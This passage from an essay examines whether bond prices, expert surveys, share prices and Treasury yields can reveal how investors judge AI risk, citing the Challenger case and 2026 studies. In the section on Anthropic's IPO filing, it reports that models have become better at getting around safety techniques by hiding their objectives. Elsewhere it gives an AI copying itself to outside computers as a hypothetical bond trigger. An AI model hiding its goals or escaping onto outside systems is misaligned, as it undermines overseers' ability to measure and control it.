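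| Risk multiple of 2 | 4% | 8% |
| Risk multiple of 4 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Risk multiple of 6 | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The earthquake row uses a formula from *Cyber bonds and their pricing models* (2019), in which the premium is 3.35% plus 1.48 times the expected loss. Even without the risk-neutral row, the same bond is consistent with a yearly probability from 1.7% to almost 12%.

Comparisons between developers would be more reliable. If one developer's bond paid 12% and another's paid 8% on identical terms, investors would consider the trigger 1.5 times as likely at the first, provided the risk multiple was the same for both, whatever its size. Changes over time are less reliable because investors' willingness to take risks changes too. Reti and Weil point out that an AI disaster would probably bring down AI shares, so these bonds would lose money when investors could least afford it. A premium might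 therefore rise simply because investors already owned too many AI shares.

Reti and Weil want part of the premium to be set by an index of each developer's safety practices rather than by investors. This surcharge would rise and fall with the index, which could draw on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. It might encourage safer behavior, but it would also build an official assessment into the payments. An outsider would have to look at the bonds' resale price to find out whether investors disagreed with the index.

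Reti and Weil add that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also stay away because they did not understand the trigger or thought that the developer knew much more than they did. An unsold bond, like an exclusion, would therefore be hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that catastrophe bonds would reveal much. Someone still has to do the expensive work of measuring the risk before investors will buy, and such bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

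### The trigger decides which disasters count

A catastrophe bond's price can reflect only disasters that meet its trigger. Reti and Weil discuss three types of trigger. A court trigger, which depends on the damages a court awards, is accurate but slow. A parametric trigger depends on something measurable, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. An index trigger depends on total losses from AI across the industry.

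In this example, investors agree on the yearly probability of four separate events, and each event that meets a bond's trigger costs them all their money:

| Event | Yearly probability | Court trigger | Parametric trigger | Index trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to outside computers but does no damage | 1.5% | No | Yes | No |
| An AI cyberattack does $20 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer liable before the bond matures | 0.5% | Yes | No | Yes |
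| A similar attack, but no court finds the developer liable in time | 1.0% | No | No | Yes |
| A pandemic that a terrorist started with AI's help, which nobody traces to AI | 0.2% | No | No | No |
| **Total probability of a payout** | | **0.5%** | **1.5%** | **1.5%** |

With a risk multiple of 4, the premium would be 2.5% on the court bond and 7.5% on both the parametric and index bonds. Those two would look equally risky, though no event triggers both. None of the premiums would reflect the risk of the pandemic, which would probably do the most harm.

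Bonds with different thresholds could help show how bad investors expected a disaster to be. If a bond that pays out after $1 billion of losses had a premium of 8%, and one that pays out after $100 billion had a premium of 2%, investors would think that about a quarter of the disasters above the lower threshold would also exceed the higher one. But prices could not show whether investors expected a disaster above the highest threshold to kill most of humanity or to be much less severe.

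Under a related proposal for "AI risk bonds," each developer would define the trigger for its own bonds before selling them. The trigger might be a model exploiting loopholes in its instructions or repeatedly making confident errors where accuracy matters. The reasoning is that no regulator can list every way AI might misbehave, and that investors would demand higher yields on bonds with badly defined triggers.

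That should work for a vague trigger, because investors would want a higher yield for not knowing when they might lose their money. But it should fail for a trigger that is too narrow. Investors lose money only if the trigger occurs, so they should accept a lower yield when that is unlikely. The developer whose bond covered the least could then appear to be the safest. Different triggers would also prevent direct comparisons between developers, which are the most reliable use of the yields.

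Another weakness of AI risk bonds as a second opinion is that investors would rely on standard measurements from accredited auditors rather than estimate probabilities directly. If the auditors all missed the same problem, the yields would not reflect it, as happened with ratings of mortgage securities.

### A price set by surveying experts

Trout proposed in 2024 to charge developers fees based on a survey of experts, an approach that needs no investors. The experts would estimate the probability of each type of disaster, and the government would estimate the harm. The fee would also depend on how much computing power the training run used, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a run at 0.1%, for example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion.

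Trout contrasts this with the fees the American government once charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running a plant more carefully. Under the AI scheme, developers would learn from the survey questions which risks they had to reduce to pay less.

The survey's method of rewarding surprisingly common answers is called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose respondents choose between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of disaster. They predict that 20% of respondents will choose the higher figure, but 35% do. One part of each respondent's score is:

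score = ln(actual share who gave that answer ÷ predicted share)

Those who chose 1% score ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.56, and those who chose 0.1% score ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.21. The method works because people usually treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the 1% figure therefore expects more people to choose it than the average respondent predicts, and so expects to score highest by choosing it.

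To counter developers' incentive to understate the risk, Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and making sure most respondents are independent experts. But the developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk, which would raise its competitors' fees. Trout would also reward whistleblowers and fine developers that coordinated their answers.

The scheme has two advantages over a bond. Developers could reveal how risky they think a model is without publishing the secret details behind that opinion, whereas bond investors might never learn what the developers think. The fee could also cover disasters that no investor would have a reason to price, including human extinction, because it doesn't depend on anyone collecting a payout.

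But the survey would be a weaker check on mistakes the experts share, because it scores them against one another. The disasters are too rare to score them against events. If nearly all the experts underestimated the same risk, the fee would be too low, and they would keep their payments even if the disaster happened.

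## Share prices and the risks of AI

Shares trade far more heavily than credit default swaps, so investors can react to news about a company within minutes. The best evidence that share prices can reveal the cause of a technical failure comes from the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger shortly after launch on January 28, 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) studied the shares of the four main companies that worked on the shuttle.

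### The Challenger explosion

The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached traders eight minutes later. By 11:52 so many people wanted to sell shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them for most of an hour. The other three companies' shares also fell at first but recovered much of the loss by the end of the day.

| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Early fall | Fall by the close |
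|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | 6.0% (first trade after the halt) | 11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 5.1% | 2.1% |

The next day's *New York Times* reported that nobody yet had any idea of the cause. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the seals in the boosters lost their springiness in the cold. In June a presidential commission blamed those seals, more than four months after investors had singled out the company that supplied them.

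A skeptical blog post, *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), objects that Morton Thiokol also depended on NASA more than the other contractors, so its shares might have fallen most even if investors did not know what had gone wrong. Maloney and Mulherin had already calculated that if investors had worried only about lost NASA sales, Morton Thiokol's shares should have fallen by about 4.5%. The actual fall reduced the company's market value by about $200 million, close to their rough estimate of what the accident eventually cost it, mostly in lost profits on future work.

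That is a good answer, but this is one accident with four suspects. A random guess would have been right one time in four, and the story might not be famous if investors had guessed wrong. Prices were also misleading at first. Just after noon, Martin Marietta's shares had fallen the most among the three companies still trading, although its fuel tank had not caused the accident.

### Why the shares gave no warning

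A NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985, Morton Thiokol had asked outside engineers for help with them three months before the accident, and its own engineers had advised against launching in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin could not discover how, or even whether, this knowledge reached traders. They found no record of Morton Thiokol insiders trading on the day of the accident, though junior engineers did not have to report their trades. Nobody seems to have made much money either, since everyone who sold Morton Thiokol shares between the explosion and the halt avoided losses of only about $114,000 in total.

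Investors had an unusually easy problem because the accident was public, each company had supplied a different part, and the company at fault was small enough for the blame to hurt it badly.

Before the launch, the share price showed no sign of the danger. Even if investors had known everything the engineers knew, the price might hardly have moved. Suppose they had seen a 1-in-50 chance that the seals would destroy the shuttle and cost the company $200 million. The expected loss would have been $4 million, or about 0.24% of the company's value. Its shares typically moved by almost eight times that much in a day.

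AI developers' share prices might reveal which developer was to blame for an AI accident in the same way, but only if the developers were publicly traded and the accident cost the one responsible a noticeable part of its market value. A $200 million loss was 12% of Morton Thiokol's market value, but it would be less than 0.01% of the value of a company worth $3 trillion.

### What AI news does to share prices

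Three studies from 2026 test whether share prices respond to news about AI. The one that comes closest to asking about danger is by Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that used both AI terms and risk terms, sorted them into recurring topics with a statistical model, and matched the topics to seven types of AI risk from a list called the MIT AI Risk Repository. This gave a daily measure of the amount of news about each type. Shen then estimated how each American company's shares responded when there was more of this news than expected. In simplified form:

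share's return = a + β × (unexpected news about the risk) + error

Economists say investors "price" a risk if high-β shares earn reliably different returns from low-β shares. Such a gap suggests that investors want a reward for holding the shares more exposed to the risk. Shen found a consistent gap for only one type of risk, misinformation. High-β shares earned about half a percentage point a month more than low-β shares after adjusting for standard influences on returns, and the result held in all 30 versions of the main test.

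The "misinformation" label is misleading, though, because the news measure peaked mostly when governments acted on AI, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act or an American president issued an executive order. Shen therefore interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy was. On that reading, investors wanted extra return for bearing the risk of unclear rules, which is a risk to companies' profits.

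The study produced no usable news measure for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations," the type of risk closest to AI escaping human control, so it could not test whether investors ignore that danger. One newspaper's coverage up to 2025 may have contained too little about this type of risk.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use rather than newspaper coverage of it, using records from January 2024 to April 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They calculated how closely each company's shares followed weekly growth in AI use, then compared the most and least exposed companies when leading developers released new models. Over the five days around a release, the most exposed companies' shares returned 1.7 percentage points more than those of the least exposed. After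 adjusting for standard influences on returns, the gap was 0.9 points and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had less effect.

The exposure measure is imperfect because OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and its customers are more technical than most. The result still suggests that investors expected new models to help some companies more than others. It doesn't show whether they thought the models were safe, since a model that was both more useful and more dangerous could easily produce the same gap.

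In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) studied companies that AI might hurt. Many banks still run on programs written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language, and companies such as IBM earn money by maintaining or replacing them. In February 2026, Anthropic promoted Claude's ability to modernize this code. Gong compared seven large software companies, such as Microsoft, with eight companies that sell maintenance or replacement of old systems and with 16 banks, insurers and payments companies that may depend on such systems.

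Over the three trading days around February 24, the service companies' shares did 6.4% worse than the software companies' shares, and the financial companies' shares did 2.6% worse. This is consistent with investors selling shares in companies whose revenue Claude threatened. But the banks' shares also fell, even though cheaper modernization should have helped them. How much each company discussed old software in its official filings had no reliable effect on how its shares performed.

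Gong treats February 24 as the event, but the service companies did only 0.9% worse on that day and the next combined, so most of the fall came on February 23, when the television network CNBC covered the story. Gong calls the study exploratory, which seems right because it covers only eight companies, all reacting to the same news.

### Bad for business or dangerous to the public

These studies mostly measure which companies investors expect to gain or lose money from AI. That can be very different from measuring danger, as some invented examples show:

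| News about an AI developer | Danger to the public | Likely effect on its shares |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor offers an equally good model at half the price | Little change | Fall |
| Its new model writes excellent software but can also break into hospital computers | Rises | Rise |
| It delays a profitable model for six months to make it safer | Falls | Fall |
| A court orders it to pay for an accident that happened last year | Little change | Fall |

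The shares rise only when the danger increases, and they fall when the developer makes its model safer. Investors might sell shares in the developer of the hacking model if they expected lawsuits or a ban, but harm to others would not by itself give them a reason to sell.

An investor who fears that Anthropic's models will kill everyone gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares to buy Coca-Cola shares, because both would become worthless. The fear might lead people to save less, which would lower asset prices in general, but it gives them no reason to avoid AI companies in particular.

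### When AI raises both profits and interest rates

Even the effect of very successful AI on share prices is uncertain. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "futile" to use share prices to infer when investors expect transformative AI to arrive, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival. The company that develops it might not be publicly traded. Even if it is, a government might nationalize the company or take most of its profits.

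Their most interesting argument concerns interest rates. A share is worth its future profits, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. In its simplest form:

share value = yearly profit ÷ discount rate

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and discount its profits at 5% a year. The company is worth $200 billion. They then learn that AI will double its profits to $20 billion. But faster economic growth would probably raise interest rates as well, and with them the discount rate:

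| Discount rate after the news | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | $400 billion |
| 8% | $250 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion |
| 12% | $167 billion |

In the last case, the shares lose a sixth of their value on news that the company's profits will double. Which case is realistic depends on how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. If they are fairly unwilling, interest rates rise a lot with growth, and share prices tend to fall. Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards, apparently by mistake, but they cite the economist John Cochrane, who thinks a fall is more realistic.

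A reader of the essay suggested comparing AI companies' share prices with those of other companies. That should remove much of the problem, since a higher interest rate lowers both. The comparison works less well if AI companies' profits lie further in the future than other companies' profits, because a higher rate reduces the value of distant profits most.

### Buying AI shares out of fear

The comparison with other shares has a deeper problem, which is that people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI could buy shares in the companies that would profit from replacing them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea mathematically. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. Chen says one of the paper's later results is wrong as stated, but that result does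 not concern share prices.

In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI's abilities that makes the economy richer but most investors poorer. Total consumption rises by 50%, but a typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and those from other companies to 1.2 times.

The household values money more when it is poorer. With the model's assumption about how much people dislike risk, an extra dollar after a singularity is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as a dollar before it. Suppose a singularity has a 1% chance of happening next year. Ignoring ordinary growth and impatience, the household would value next year's dividend on a share that now pays $1 as follows:

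AI share: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × 3.16 × $3.20 ≈ $1.09

Other share: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × 3.16 × $1.20 ≈ $1.03

If the household did not expect to become poorer, the factor of 3.16 would disappear and the AI dividend would be worth only about $1.02. Most of the extra value comes from fear. A few cents' difference in one year's dividend becomes a large difference in the share price, because the same chance recurs every year. The model's prices, as multiples of the current yearly dividend, are:

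| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

As a singularity becomes more likely, AI shares become more expensive compared with other shares. But the risk of extinction makes them cheaper, because shares are no protection against it.

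AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as other shares, relative to dividends, in two different scenarios. In the first, a singularity has a 0.8% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction. In the second, the yearly chance is 1%, and a singularity causes extinction one time in five. The prices themselves are also nearly the same in both scenarios. So an outsider who saw only these prices could hardly tell a world with no extinction risk from one where the risk is 0.2% a year.

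It is unclear how many people buy AI shares for protection. Chen points out that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This fits the model, but ordinary optimism about profits would explain it just as well. The model also depends on most people being unable to buy shares in private AI companies. If they could buy them, they could protect themselves more fully, and most of the extra value of listed AI shares would disappear. A large AI developer that sold shares to the public could therefore slightly lower the price of other AI shares without AI becoming safer or less profitable.

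### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. American law requires such a filing to describe the main risks to investors, and the company and its directors can be sued if the description is misleading. This makes the filing a useful check on Anthropic's voluntary statements about safety.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares their 69,800 words with the 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length is a poor guide to danger, because lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The second-longest list in the comparison, at 50,400 words, is from a quantum-computing company.

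Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure whether its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals people intend) "may decline." It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

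Anthropic's staff have been blunter in public. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September a researcher who had just resigned accused leading developers of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the researcher. The State of AI quotes Hubinger as saying that the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade is above 10%, and that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people.

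Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot." Nolan calls the filing's warnings perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Both descriptions are fair, since Nolan compares the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's usual statements.

The law partly explains the difference. A prospectus has to cover what could hurt investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's prospectus has little about the risks to everybody else, and wants AI companies to publish a second one for the public. That would fill a gap, because much harm to other people never costs investors anything.

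### What a traded Anthropic share could add

By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if it can't. Anthropic's August risk report treated the resulting speed-up in research as a danger to monitor. If Mowshowitz is right, investors would be paying for that speed-up. The shares might well go up if investors learned that Anthropic had passed its early warning threshold.

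Sales news would probably move the share price most. Mowshowitz reports that people betting on future events in prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after its quarterly revenue grew by "only" 45%.

Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little power to act on their worries. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the board.

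At an ordinary company, a falling share price can lead shareholders to replace the managers or a competitor to buy the company cheaply. Anthropic's founders could prevent both. They can also ignore investors for a while, because the company had $131 billion on hand. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and may need to raise more money. A low share price would make raising money harder and reduce the value of employees' shares, so investors would still have some influence.

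Anthropic's legal structure also makes its share price harder to interpret. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors therefore have to guess how much profit it will give up for safety. Suppose they see a 20% chance that Anthropic will hold back its best model for a year, which would cut the company's value by 10%. That possibility lowers its share price by 2%. If Anthropic then does hold the model back, the shares fall by about another 8%, and an outsider could easily take the fall as a sign of trouble when it was caused by a sensible precaution.

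A developer's share price would be most useful after a specific incident. If someone used several developers' models in a damaging cyberattack, share prices might show within hours which one investors expected to bear the cost, as they did with Morton Thiokol. A fall in every developer's shares would suggest that investors expected new rules for the whole industry. This comparison would work best if OpenAI's shares also traded publicly. It would work poorly for Google's AI models, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns so much from other businesses.

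## Government bond yields and transformative AI

Government bonds avoid some of the problems with AI shares. A US Treasury bond pays the same amount whichever company builds the best model and however much profit that company keeps. Its price depends heavily on how much investors value future money compared with money now, and that would change if they expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone.

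In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to judge when investors expected transformative AI. They looked at real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) and concluded that investors did not expect it soon. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) and revised that paper in 2026.

### Why both hope and fear should raise interest rates

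Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them by then. Someone who expects humanity to die out has little reason to save either. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. In its simplest form:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (dislike of unequal consumption × yearly growth in consumption)

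Impatience is people's preference for having things sooner. The dislike of unequal consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they consume more. If it is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and the dislike of unequal consumption at 1. The first two cases below are theirs, and the other two are invented:

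| What savers expect | Impatience | Yearly chance of extinction | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| An AI boom | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth and some risk of extinction | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Somewhat faster growth | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |

The last two cases have the same interest rate, so an outsider who saw a 6% rate could not tell whether savers were frightened or optimistic. This was not a problem for Chow and colleagues, who wanted to know when AI would arrive rather than whether it would be safe. In their full model, the 30-year real rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that transformative AI kills everyone goes from 0% to 100%.

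Uncertainty lowers interest rates because people who are unsure how well off they will be tend to save more. Under standard assumptions, it lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth times the square of a parameter that measures how much people dislike unequal consumption. If that parameter is 2 and the standard deviation of yearly growth rises from 2 to 10 percentage points, the rate falls by about 1.9 points. So AI could raise expected growth and still lower interest rates if it also made the future much harder to predict.

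*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mainly gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter less to them. If it produced entirely new goods, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, people might want to save a great deal to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep rates from rising in a boom, though the risk of extinction would still raise them.

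### What Chow and colleagues infer from low rates

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because these bonds' yields measure real interest rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared changes in real rates with changes in professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations, using data from up to 89 countries. On average, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about half a point higher.

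The direction was consistent, but expected growth explained no more than 10% of the variation in these changes. To avoid outliers, the researchers left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The results therefore support the formula for ordinary changes in growth but provide little evidence about whether it holds for a jump from 2% to 30%.

Evidence on how extinction risk would affect interest rates can only be indirect. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither shows what would happen to interest rates if everyone faced the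 same risk.

For their forecast, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. They then calculated how much different expectations about its arrival should add to the 30-year real rate:

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
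| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

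That conclusion is reasonable for the last two rows of the table, since nobody could overlook a rise of 6.5 points, but it is much weaker for the first two. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's simplicity. But the gap is larger than the 1.1 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add, so investors could have held that belief without it being detectable in the rate.

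The level of interest rates has since become even harder to interpret. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that borrowing to build data centers is pushing rates up, though a fall in housing investment has offset this for now. Such borrowing raises rates regardless of what anyone believes about the risk of extinction. A Reuters columnist also linked rising borrowing costs in 2026 to AI, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years, but blamed an oil shock for part of the turmoil in bond markets at the time. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

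### Betting on the end of the world

The most serious objection is that investors who expect transformative AI may have no good way to profit from that belief, in which case bond prices would not reflect it.

A trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2035 could bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding bonds with an average maturity of around 20 years would lose roughly 60%, so a $1 million bet against it would make about $600,000. But the trader benefits only if other investors recognize the danger and rates rise while there is still time to spend the money. If other investors recognize it only on the last day, the bet will lose money until then.

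A bet on a boom has a similar flaw, because it might pay off only once everyone is so rich that the winnings hardly matter.

The trader could spend their savings instead, which makes sense for them but barely affects the market. Chow and colleagues put privately held US government debt at about $17 trillion. If a billionaire sold $10 billion of it and spent the proceeds, that would be less than 0.1% of the total, and other investors would readily buy the bonds. Moving interest rates much would probably take tens of millions of ordinary savers doing the same. On this view, a low rate reflects what most people with savings believe, and a few well-informed people could be very worried about AI without affecting it.

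Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their original essay. They called the bet on rising rates "get rich or die trying" and admitted that it fails if AI kills everyone before markets react. But they thought that anyone who refused the bet for this reason had to believe both that the takeover would be extremely sudden and that investors would fail to see it coming. If the danger becomes obvious over several years, rates should rise while the trader can still enjoy the profit.

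People who fear extinction can benefit from borrowing even if other investors never come to share their view. If there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year and the interest rate is 0%, someone who borrows $10 today has a 50% chance of never repaying it, so the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment is $10. Such people should therefore borrow, and their borrowing should push rates up.

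This is a good answer to the claim that such people have no way to act on their fear. But they may still be too few to move rates much, since lenders limit how much each of them can borrow. The bet on bonds could have a larger effect because professional investors can take positions many times the size of their own savings, but they would do so only if they expected the rest of the market to agree with them fairly soon. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most wealthy savers did not expect transformative AI within a decade, but we can infer little from them about what the best-informed investors thought.

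### Thirty model releases

Studying how yields change around AI news avoids having to work out what their level should be. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026) examines yields on ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

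Yields fell after AI releases, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument suggests they should rise when a release brings transformative AI closer. The average decline was more than ten basis points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reports that the MIT researchers were "very, very surprised."

Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release, possibly because news leaked from outside experts who had early access to some of the models. The close spacing of the releases is a harder problem. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025 alone, so a single day could fall two weeks after one release and one week before another. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases near it.

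Bond yields move for many reasons, so the pattern could still be a coincidence. The researchers checked this in two main ways. First, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates as around the real ones. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the whole yield record forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but the researchers had to leave out releases after early July 2025.

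They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from the website Metaculus. Its users predict when someone will first announce a general AI system that can pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on knowledge tests. The typical forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases ("faster") and later around the time of 13 ("slower").

The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least as large as those observed if the releases had no effect, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

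| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 "faster" | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 "slower" | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strong for the "faster" releases over the shorter period and weaker otherwise. A third test gave a consistent result over the shorter period, with yields tending to fall more when a forecast moved further toward an earlier date.

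The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023 could also explain some of the decline in yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude model four days later, when investors were buying safe bonds because they were worried about banks. Removing that date, or any other single date, made little difference. The declines around "faster" releases also remained when the researchers adjusted for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the mood of the news. But there were few releases, and removing certain combinations of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant.

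Oddly, yields did not rise around the "slower" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the "faster" ones.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all of those models were closed, so customers could use them only through the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download, modify and run them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed models and 23 open ones from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

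Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points from 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it. They rose by 11 to 15 basis points around open releases. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

The gap between open and closed releases was statistically strong, but the rise around open releases was less certain and in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Open models tended to be less capable and were more often Chinese, but neither difference explained the gap. Metaculus forecasts didn't explain it either, since they moved similarly around both kinds of release. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between "faster" and "slower" releases, which seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's result. But that comparison mixed open and closed models, whose effects could have canceled out.

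Björkegren's result makes it harder to claim that yields fall because AI is advancing, since open and closed models use very similar technology. Who is likely to profit might matter more. A closed model mostly enriches its developer and investors, while an open one lets many companies build their own products, and those companies may borrow to do so. That borrowing would raise interest rates.

Fear of open models could also explain the difference. Critics warn that anyone can remove these models' safeguards and that developers cannot recall the models after release. If investors shared that worry, an open release would raise the perceived risk of extinction and push yields up. Faster and more widely shared growth would also push yields up, so the rise cannot show whether investors welcomed the open models or feared them.

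### What investors may have believed

Andrews and Farboodi estimated that an average release lowered long-term real yields by about 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary dates. They first interpreted this fall with a model much like Chow and colleagues' formula. If the fall came entirely from a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, then that chance fell by 0.098 points per release. If it came entirely from slower expected growth, and the model's parameter for dislike of unequal consumption is 2, then expected annual growth fell by half as much, or 0.049 points.

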